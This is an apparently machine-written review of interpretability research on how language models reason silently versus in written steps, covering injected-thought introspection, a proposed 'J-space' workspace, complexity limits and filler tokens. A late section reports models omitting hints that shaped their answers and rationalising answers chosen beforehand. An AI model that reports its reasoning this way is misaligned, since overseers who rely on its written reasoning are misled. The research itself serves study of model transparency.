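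Later work traced part of the mechanism in open models. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the network answers "no" by default, and features that respond to unusual activity can suppress that answer. Familiar names similarly suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the ability to tell whether there was an injection appeared only with preference training.

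Gemma's ability to detect injections also depended on the role it played. It was most reliable as the assistant, but it made up detections when the prompt asked it to write a scene about an AI reporting its internal state. Some reports therefore depend on real internal activity, but changing the story can remove that dependence.

### Reporting how a choice was made

An injected concept is very unlike anything a model normally encounters. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about something more ordinary, the importance a model gives to different considerations when choosing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices by 100 imaginary people. One of them, Macbeth, chose between flats that differed in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each consideration a random weight between −100 and 100 and calculated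 each choice from the total:

score of an option = Σ weight × value of that consideration

The training examples included the choices but not the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense could not help the model guess them. For example, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

After training, the researchers used thousands of new choices to estimate how heavily the models actually weighed each consideration. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not been trained on the choices. The researchers then trained the models to report the weights for half of the imaginary people, which raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. This training also improved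 reports about preferences that the models already had.

A correlation of 0.5 means that the reports accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights, but that is far better than guessing. The models may have done better here than Haiku did with addition because their training text contained no ready-made explanation of how Macbeth chooses flats. Haiku could draw on the familiar school method to explain its addition, but that was not the method it used.

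Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examined their own decisions. A model that learns to choose high ceilings may also learn to say it likes them, without that description depending on the process that makes the choice. Researchers could test this by finding and changing the internal activity that determines how much weight ceiling height gets. If the reported weight changed along with the choices, the report would depend on the same activity as the decision. If only the choices changed, the model would have learned to describe its behaviour accurately without drawing on the process that produces it.

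## Automatic and deliberate processing in the same model

If a model's report of a choice drew on the same internal activity as the choice, changing that activity would change both. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic described representations that behave much like this. They looked for activity that a model could put into words if asked, and found that the model also uses it for silent reasoning. When they altered that activity, some routine work, such as continuing a passage in the right language, went on as usual. This is the most direct evidence so far that a single network contains a division resembling the one between intuition and reasoning.

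### Global workspace theory

The researchers took their predictions from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in a 1988 book. The theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, that work in parallel and largely in isolation. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other systems. People can then describe that information, keep it in mind and reason with it, while well-practised skills continue without using the workspace. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version of the theory, in which information enters the workspace suddenly, when activity that would otherwise die away "ignites" and becomes strong and widespread.

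The theory concerns access, meaning which information a person can use and report. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether consciousness involves more than access, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. They selected representations only by whether the model could report them, then tested whether those representations had the other properties of a workspace.

### How the Jacobian lens works

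The Jacobian lens measures how a slight change in the middle of the network affects what the model goes on to say. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate one matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The derivative gives the change in each number of the final vector for a tiny change in each number of the earlier one. The average covers many positions in a thousand passages of ordinary text. The reading is the same as for the logit lens, except that the matrix first converts the vector into the form the last layer uses:

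reading at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

The averaging separates what a representation stands for from how the model uses it in a particular passage. In a question about a spider's legs, strengthening the representation of "spider" may make the model more likely to say "8". In a text about silk, it would make other words more likely. Across a thousand passages, these effects mostly cancel out, leaving a general tendency to say "spider".

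The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, so it often doesn't show the intermediate steps. On one question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The tuned lens showed "red" almost from the point where the Jacobian lens became readable.

### The J-space

The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, or word-vector, at each layer. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough word-vectors combined could reproduce any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activity that a small number of word-vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 were typically active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

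Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. For example, after a list that so far contained only "shark", the readings included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the list's words so far were present at each comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the colours displaced most of the animals almost immediately.

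The readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network. They showed abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way through, and after that mainly the next token. In the middle layers, they could show work unrelated to the output. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the model wrote only the sentence, but "nine" appeared in the readings and then, in later layers, "seven".

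To check that reports depend on the J-space, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. It answered "soccer", but after they replaced the "soccer" vector with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". In a stricter test, they built a representation of each concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 6% or 7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

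### Changing a step in silent reasoning

The same kind of swap can test whether the model reasons with these representations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider before it can answer. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appeared in the readings. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the stream contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

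A similar swap changed a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" already appeared in the readings at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so this is planning in the strong sense.

Earlier work on questions like the one about Dallas examined only a few hand-picked cases in production models. Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-hop questions and replaced the true bridge with one chosen at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high given that only one particular wrong answer counted as a success.

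Swapping the bridge, "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8" for "6". This would be expected if the model first finds the bridge and then uses it. If the "spider" vector worked only because it contains a trace of "8", both swaps should take effect in the same layers.

The researchers also built a representation of each bridge without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the bridge in different ways. The part inside the J-space accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. When they swapped the rest while holding the bridge's J-space activity at its original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. The rest therefore seems to have affected answers mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

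Some problems have more than one hidden step. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49. Its readings showed 21 most strongly about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching showed that the same layers mattered for each step.

A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to fit China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, and 101 did when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. In most failures, the original word's vector was already weak before the swap, so the model may have kept the information in a form that the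 lens can't read.

### One fact, two uses

The experiments most relevant to intuition and reasoning gave the model tasks that depended on the same information but used it differently. In one, the model read a passage in Spanish that never named the language. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read its instructions:

| Task | Usual response | After the swap |
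|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name its country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in every task, but it affected the response only when the model had to name the language or infer something from it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, one of which the swap leaves intact.

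The unchanged continuation shows that the model can keep writing Spanish without relying on that part of the J-space, but the J-space may still play a role normally. Every word of the passage is evidence that the next one should be Spanish, and that evidence could outweigh the effect of a single altered vector.

A second experiment avoids some of this uncertainty, because in one task the information was missing from the readings. The experiment used the character count that Claude keeps to break lines at the right width. When Sonnet 4.5 was only continuing a passage, it broke the lines correctly, but no numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, it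 answered F, and the swap changed this to S. The model evidently had the count in every case, but the count entered the J-space only when the question required it.

The pattern was the same for grammar. When the model had to predict the next word of a story in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" didn't appear in the readings. It did appear when the model was asked when the story took place.

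Psychologists also study deliberate control by asking people to hold back an obvious response. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested for Claude. The model read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. The model therefore needed that early representation to hold back the obvious answer, but not to give it.

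Information outside the J-space can still influence a model that denies noticing it. Viswanath repeated the injected-thought experiment on Llama 70B, splitting each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. When given the outside part, the model denied any injection, but Viswanath found that this part still had causal effects.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing most of the J-space at once. At every position, and across a range of layers, they found the ten most active word-vectors and removed them from the stream. They spared the vectors of the ten words the model was likeliest to say next, so that they would disrupt its thinking more than its speech. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks:

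| Effect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, judging grammar |
| Score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, decoding a cipher, trivia questions, summaries, translation, sonnets |
| Much smaller loss with written steps than without | School mathematics problems (two tasks) |

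The strongest version of the intervention reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. Removing the J-space had much less effect on most predictions in ordinary text. The predictions it disrupted often depended on something the model had worked out from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. The altered model still wrote fluently but made more generic predictions.

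The mathematics result supports the idea that the J-space stores intermediate results, since written steps reduce the need to hold them internally.

Removing the J-space may interfere with coming up with new content as well as with reasoning. In all five tasks where performance held up, the model could choose from a few options or copy words from the prompt, while the tasks where performance fell most required it to produce something new. For example, the model did well on multiple-choice questions about facts but badly on trivia. The Spanish and line-length experiments are better evidence for the division between automatic and deliberate processing because they compare different uses of the same information.

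Removing the J-space also made the model's descriptions of its own inner life flat and mechanical. Its descriptions of someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years became flat and mechanical too, so the effect is not specific to what the model says about itself.

### Nanda's alternative and replication

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on language-model interpretability, wrote one of the invited replies. He is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace.

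Nanda also considers a simpler explanation for the two-hop results. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the word "champagne" could activate a general idea of Frenchness, and "capital city" a general idea of capitals. Added together, these might produce "Paris" without the model identifying France as an intermediate step. This would be an intuition-like process, and the attribution graph for Dallas did not rule out the same possibility.

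If this explanation were right, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate item, the country, since both would contain the same Frenchness. In Claude's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate item worked considerably better, so Nanda thinks the explanation is unlikely for these models.

It also fits poorly with another of Gurnee and colleagues' examples. They gave the model a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. By the end of the prompt, the readings contained words like "repeat" or "switch", whichever suited the outcome, and swapping these changed the letter the model gave. Nanda found this example especially convincing because a decision to switch is distinct from both the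 outcome and the letter.

Nanda and two colleagues then tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with mixed results:

- Swapping a word in the J-space had a weak effect on what the model said it was thinking of.
- Asking the model to hold something in mind had a moderate effect on the readings.
- Tests with foreign-language questions and misspelt words worked.
- Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed.
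- On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge.

The simpler explanation predicts the last of these. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because they used closely related pairs like France and Paris, and that the failures could come from mistakes in the experiment or from Qwen being a weaker model. Even so, the best evidence that the J-space carries steps of reasoning comes from Claude, and the replication supports the general idea more than the results on reasoning.

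In the Qwen work, the researchers also found that when a sentence was ambiguous, the readings included tokens that each stand for a whole Chinese phrase, such as "what does it mean". One test sentence was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when the researchers suppressed these tokens, it could miss the joke and praise eggs as a healthy breakfast. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. If it is confirmed, the J-space may contain signs of what kind of processing the model is about to do, as well as the results of processing.

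Others can test the method with fairly little computation, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten passages work almost as well as a thousand. *JLence* applies it to Qwen and Gemma models of up to about 9 billion parameters on a single Mac. A LessWrong post describes a failed replication on GPT-2, but that model is much smaller and older and may do less silent reasoning.

### How closely this resembles a workspace

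The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark, partly because it arose in training without anyone designing it. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a base model too, so next-token prediction alone can produce it. But Dehaene and Naccache describe important differences from the brain.

In people, a faint image shown at the threshold of awareness tends to produce either a strong, widespread response or very little, a pattern called ignition. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model. They blended the input vectors for two countries and placed the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the model's activity shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it settled on one country or the other. This looks like ignition, though it is unclear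 whether the two countries compete for a limited space, as global workspace theory requires.

The brain uses loops between regions to keep information active in its workspace. A standard transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, though its successive layers, and the text it writes and reads back, may do a similar job. The model also has less need than a person to keep earlier results active, because attention can look them up.

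In another reply, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these form a unified stream, with common rules for what enters it and how it affects the rest of the network. The strongest is that this stream is a global workspace as the theory describes it, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting the same information to all of them. They think the evidence strongly supports the weakest claim and somewhat supports the middle one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified separate modules.

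The researchers found evidence of something like broadcasting. In the workspace layers, MLPs amplify the J-space's word-vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of attention heads is especially good at copying these vectors between positions. When the researchers switched off these heads, the model reported injected concepts 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce the rate.

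Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens searches for directions with a large effect on the output, so it is less surprising that these directions also have large effects inside the network. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a similar objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that a workspace defined by what a model can report is bound to pass tests of reportability, and that reasoning and broadcasting naturally go along with being reportable.

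This criticism of the experiments on report is fair, and it weakens the evidence for broadcasting, but it is less convincing about the division between tasks. If the word-vectors were simply the ones that most influence what the model writes, swapping "Spanish" for "French" should have disrupted the Spanish text at least as much as the answer about currency.

Hoel also doubts that the layers divide neatly into an early part, a workspace and an output part. That pattern is clear in Sonnet 4.5, but someone else's early analysis of open models found no sharp boundaries, and Nanda's results for Qwen were less tidy than those for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues say that the change is more gradual in some models, and that they drew the boundary between the workspace and the output layers partly after seeing the data. The three-part layout may therefore exist in only a few models. The swap experiments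 don't depend on this layout, because they show directly what happens when a representation changes.

The lens itself has other limits. Because it reads only single tokens, it misses "Tchaikovsky", which takes several. Swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Making the swap with an extended version of the lens that handles whole words changed the answer from Russian to German. The readings are also lists of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without showing how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some readings. Nobody yet knows how the model selects what enters the J-space.

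### What "automatic" means

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a process in a language model could count as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. But if "automatic" is defined this way, the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space is true by definition. To test the claim, researchers have to decide which tasks are automatic before they run the experiments.

Continuing a text and breaking lines are easy to classify as automatic, since the model was trained on enormous amounts of text that involve both. The list of fourteen tasks is harder to sort in advance. The model could answer multiple-choice exam questions without its J-space, although they take most people some effort. Its translation got much worse without the J-space, even though fluent bilinguals can often translate with little effort.

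The researchers propose a more useful criterion, which is that a model should need the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the prompt requires, but not when the result always goes to the same place. For example, a model may need to use a country to find its capital, language or currency, but it uses the character count in ordinary writing only to help decide when to start a new line. The researchers don't know how generally this holds and can't yet predict whether a given task will need the J-space. One test would be to train a model heavily on a single task that needs the J-space at first, and check whether the model gradually stops needing it, as people's skills become automatic with practice.

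Even if the criterion works, "automatic" in this sense would not mean the same as "intuition-like". To break a line, the model computes how many characters it has written and uses that number in a later step. Reasoning-like processes need intermediate results of this kind, but the model uses this one without bringing it into the J-space. The J-space can also contain plain associations, such as "ocean" after "shark". The division that Gurnee and colleagues found is closer to Evans and Stanovich's distinction between processes that require working memory and those that don't. A step outside the J-space may still be part of a chain of inference, so researchers can't conclude from the Jacobian lens alone that a model went straight from cues to an answer.

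## Limits on silent reasoning and the role of written steps

A model that has to answer immediately must fit all its reasoning into one forward pass, whether or not the steps enter the J-space. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough chain of steps will not fit. Writing down intermediate results removes this limit, but the written steps don't always show how the model reached its answer.

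### A chain longer than the network is deep

Suppose a prompt lists eight arrows and asks where someone will be after starting at A and following all eight:

A→F, F→C, C→H, H→B, B→G, G→D, D→E, E→K

The obvious method is to look up one arrow at a time. One layer finds that A leads to F, the next uses F to find C, and so on. Each lookup depends on the previous result, so each needs its own layer. A four-layer network using this method would get as far as B and have to guess the rest.

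Another method follows more arrows with the same number of layers. In the first layer, every entry reads the entry it points to. A's entry then records that C is two arrows away, and C's entry records that B is two arrows away. In the second layer, A's entry reads C's and records that B is four arrows away. In the third, it reads B's entry, which by then records that K is four arrows from B, and so reaches K, eight arrows from A. Each layer doubles the distance, so ten layers could cover 1,024 arrows. The small models that tracked shuffled objects combined neighbouring shuffles in much the same way.

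A language model can't always use this method, because attention reads only earlier positions. The list has to be in a helpful order, or the model needs extra positions after the list to do the work. Even then, longer chains require more layers, so any particular network can use the method only on chains up to some length.

### What the theory proves

Complexity theorists describe this limit by comparing a transformer to a circuit. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate can check whether all, any or most of its inputs are on, and checking for "most" lets a circuit count.

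*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer with no written steps can solve only problems in TC0. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still point to this limit.

TC0 includes problems such as multiplication, division and sorting. Theorists believe that it excludes some problems that need many dependent steps. One is deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of arrows. Another is simulating an arbitrary finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads its input.

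Written steps extend what a transformer can compute, but a few of them add little:

| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still at most the problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Enough to simulate any finite automaton |
| Up to some fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of *n* |
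| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the positive results by showing that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token the transformer writes records the step the machine just took. The next forward pass computes the machine's current state from those tokens and carries out one more step.

These results apply to a fixed network as its input gets longer, so they show that the network must eventually fail but not at what length. For any single length, a large enough network could in principle store every answer. The proofs also assume that the network stores numbers with limited precision, and they depend on the unproven assumption that TC0 excludes the harder problems. In September 2026, He, Fan and colleagues still listed the version of this assumption that matters most here as an open question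 in *Ceiling of a Task*.

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal compare other ways of giving a network more computation. If the number of layers grows in proportion to log *n*, a transformer can solve the route-finding problem, as the doubling method suggests. Widening a fixed number of layers is much less effective, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the input length for the network to go beyond TC0.

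### Testing the limit with rotations

He and colleagues tested these predictions on a puzzle in which an object has 60 possible orientations and the model has to combine a list of rotations whose order matters. If the standard conjecture is true, no circuit of fixed depth can do noticeably better than guessing once the list is long enough.

Small transformers were trained to answer without written steps, with the correct running result provided after every rotation as guidance. Networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rotations respectively, far more than one rotation per layer.

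Four-layer networks that wrote down the result of every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template before the network answered, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

In practice, networks can fall short of what is theoretically possible. On another puzzle with 60 possible results, a shallow circuit can in principle find every answer, but networks without written steps got only a quarter of the longest lists right because training had not found that circuit.

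He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on a verbal version of the rotation puzzle. The largest solved 62% of the puzzles with four rotations when it could write out its reasoning, but no model got more than 3% right without written reasoning. The Qwen models probably failed because they lacked practice. They had enough layers, since a four-layer network trained on the task could follow about 30 rotations. Models similarly seem to need practice with particular kinds of facts before they can combine them silently.

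### How writing a step removes the limit

A model that identifies John Lennon in too late a layer to look up his spouse can write his name, which makes it available to every layer in the next pass. Likewise, a four-layer network following a chain of arrows could write each letter it reaches (F, C, H, B, G, D, E and K), so it would need only one lookup per pass to find K.

When a model writes out its steps, the text serves as external memory. Pan and colleagues describe research that identified "iteration heads", attention heads that attend to the model's latest written result and carry it into the next step. Each pass through the model may only recall one association, as Simon's doctor does at each step. The whole sequence is reasoning-like because each step uses the result of the previous one.

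Written steps also have to be the right size for a model to learn from them. He and colleagues trained some networks to write down only some of the running results, so the networks had to combine several rotations between written results. None did better than guessing. Networks of the same depth could combine more rotations than that in a single pass, so these networks presumably struggled to learn the method.

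Written reasoning helps models much more with some tasks than others. An analysis of 20 benchmarks, cited by Pan and colleagues, found large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small or even negative effects elsewhere. Another study they cite tested models on psychological tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate, and found that written reasoning substantially lowered the models' accuracy too.

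### Facts that never appear together

Written steps can also help when the network has more than enough layers. In *Why Think Step by Step?* (2023), Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman attributed this to the training data. Texts usually discuss closely related things, so a model may learn about A and B from some texts and about B and C from others, without seeing A and C together.

Suppose some texts show that roads are wet 90% of the time when it rains. Others show that traffic is slow 80% of the time on wet roads and 30% of the time on dry ones. No text mentions both rain and traffic. If rain affects traffic only through the state of the roads, the chance of slow traffic when it rains is:

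0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

If a model has never learned how rain and traffic are related and has to answer immediately, it may fall back on how often traffic is slow in general. If it first writes whether the roads are wet, it can use what it has learned about how rain affects roads and how road conditions affect traffic. When it is raining, it will write "wet" 90% of the time and "dry" 10% of the time, and its answers will average out to the correct 75% chance of slow traffic.

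Prystawski and colleagues proved that this advantage exists for a simple chain of variables. They then trained language models on data from larger artificial networks of variables. Writing out intermediate variables helped only when the training examples grouped together variables that strongly influenced each other. With such examples, models that wrote intermediate steps also needed much less data than models trained on all the variables at once.

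This fits the experiments with invented facts, in which models could usually combine the facts in writing but not silently. The models had learned to look up each fact separately.

### Tokens without content

If written steps help because they record results, meaningless tokens should be much less useful. Early experiments supported this. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced models' written reasoning with dots and found that the dots did not help.

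Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small transformers could learn to use dots in place of written reasoning steps, but only with special training on tasks that split into parallel parts. One task was deciding whether any three items in a list added up to zero. Dots suit this task because the network can check different combinations at different positions.

Recent large models can use filler without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting dots, numbers or letters between a question and the place for its answer. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations. Filler before the question didn't help, and scrambled sequences of numbers or letters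 helped less than ordered ones.

The gain was small when the model had to add two numbers it had recalled, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, but these questions show most clearly what happens at the dots. Using the logit lens, Brauer and colleagues could read the first number (74) mainly at the early dots and the second (6) at later ones. The sum, 80, appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

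To test whether the answer depended on this activity, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored activity at 100 dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time. The activity at the dots therefore influences the answer, though the model also uses information from elsewhere.

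Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden intermediate results without telling their method what to look for. They gave the 50 tokens that stood out most at the filler positions to another language model to interpret, and this recovered between 82% and 94% of the results. Someone with access to the network's internals can therefore often tell what it computed at those positions, even though the visible text is only a row of dots.

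Filler still can't replace written steps. He and colleagues point out that it widens the computation without deepening it, because the network doesn't put its results into the dots, so none return to the first layer. The readings from the equations support this. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as in an ordinary forward pass, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The equations needed only a few steps, which probably fit within the network's depth. Filler seems to make such short chains more reliable, but there is no reason to expect it to make very long ones possible.

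### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

A model may write a correct derivation for an answer it had already chosen, and Brauer and colleagues review evidence of similar behavior. Some models gave plausible reasons for an answer without mentioning a misleading cue in the prompt that had influenced it. Newer models trained to reason in writing also often left out hints they had used, in some tests more than 80% of the time. On ordinary comparison questions, models sometimes appeared to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards.

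*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that probes of a model's internal states can sometimes detect a rough signal of the final answer near the start of a chain of thought, especially on questions that depend more on meaning than on explicit steps. But answers read from this signal were less accurate than those the models gave when they had to reply without written steps. Precise information about the answer usually appeared only near the end of the chain. The early signal resembles a hunch, and on harder questions the model still has to work out the answer.

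In a more direct test, He et al. let open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their written reasoning, then replaced it with filler and made them answer at once. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the harder 2024 AIME, an American exam for strong school students, the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points.

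They also cut the largest model's AIME reasoning short:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Problems where the kept part contains the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 13% |
| 50% | 38% | 33% |
| 75% | 68% | 60% |

The model's accuracy rose as more of the kept passages included the answer, which is good evidence that, on these problems, it usually reached the answer while writing. If it had chosen most of its answers at the start, it should already have done well with only a quarter of the reasoning.

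Putting the sentences of the finished reasoning in random order changed accuracy by less than five points. The order may still have been essential while the model was writing, because the test shuffled the sentences only after the model had worked out the answer. At that point, the model only needed to find the sentence that stated it.

Changing a number halfway through, as with the memorised proof, is a better test of whether one step depends on another. Brauer and colleagues cite one study in which a small model trained on artificial tasks did use its written intermediate results. This is harder to test on long, difficult problems in ordinary language, because a good model may correct the altered number.

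### How difficulty separates the cases

The two sets of findings are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of questions. A model doesn't need written steps for a question it can answer in one forward pass, so the steps it writes may simply justify an answer it already has. But when a question takes more dependent steps than a forward pass can carry out, the model has to work through some of them in the written text.

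Which of these cases applies depends on the model. The models that He and colleagues tested could still solve between 13% and 33% of MATH-500 without their written reasoning, and the largest model solved the most. A larger model may therefore be able to skip written steps that a smaller one needs.

More recent models can do much more without writing out their steps, as GPT-6 Astra's ten-hop lookups show. Astra probably doesn't need some of the written explanations that an older model needed. But its success on chained lookups doesn't show that it could silently do other kinds of tasks, such as solving an AIME problem.

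He and colleagues' mathematics experiments are more limited than their rotation puzzles because nobody knows how well the best possible shallow circuit could do on MATH-500 or AIME. The models had also learned to rely on a written solution, so replacing it with filler may have confused them. The drops in accuracy show how much these particular models depended on their written reasoning, which may be more than a differently trained network would need.

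Even when a model needs its written steps, they may omit some of what influenced its answer. In the proofs by He and colleagues, the text must carry information that helps produce the answer, but it need not be complete or understandable to people. For example, a misleading hint could affect which approach a model takes, and the model could then work through that approach in writing without mentioning the hint. Still, Brauer and colleagues cite work arguing that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing from a reader when the task requires written steps. A long derivation of a difficult result is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a short explanation of an easy one.

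### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some researchers have tried to get the extra depth that written steps provide without writing any text. The model uses a vector from inside the network as its next input instead of choosing a token at the end of a forward pass. This vector returns to the first layer, as a written token would, and can carry much more information than a token, but nobody can read it as text.

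This doesn't remove the depth limit unless the number of vectors can grow with the problem. He and colleagues show that a fixed number of such steps is equivalent to a deeper network of fixed depth, which also fails once the chain is long enough. The same applies to networks that run through their layers a fixed number of times.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined what a model of this kind computes in its vectors. They used a training method called CODI. The same model learns to solve problems with written steps and with six vectors instead, and training pushes its internal activity just before the answer to be similar in both cases. Their model had only three layers and worked on arithmetic problems with this rule:

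new value = (old value × next input + 1), keeping only the remainder after division by 50

With inputs 3, 4 and 6, the value starts at 3. It then becomes 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and finally 13 × 6 + 1 = 79, which leaves 29.

On two-step problems like this, the model formed the intermediate value, 13 in the example, and used it. Probes and the logit lens could detect this value in the vectors. When Liang and Pan gave the model a wrong second input, they could restore the right answer by replacing the activity at the start of the vector sequence with activity from a correct run. The last input mostly went directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with the intermediate value. This is a reasoning-like process. On three-step problems, the model formed both intermediate values it needed.

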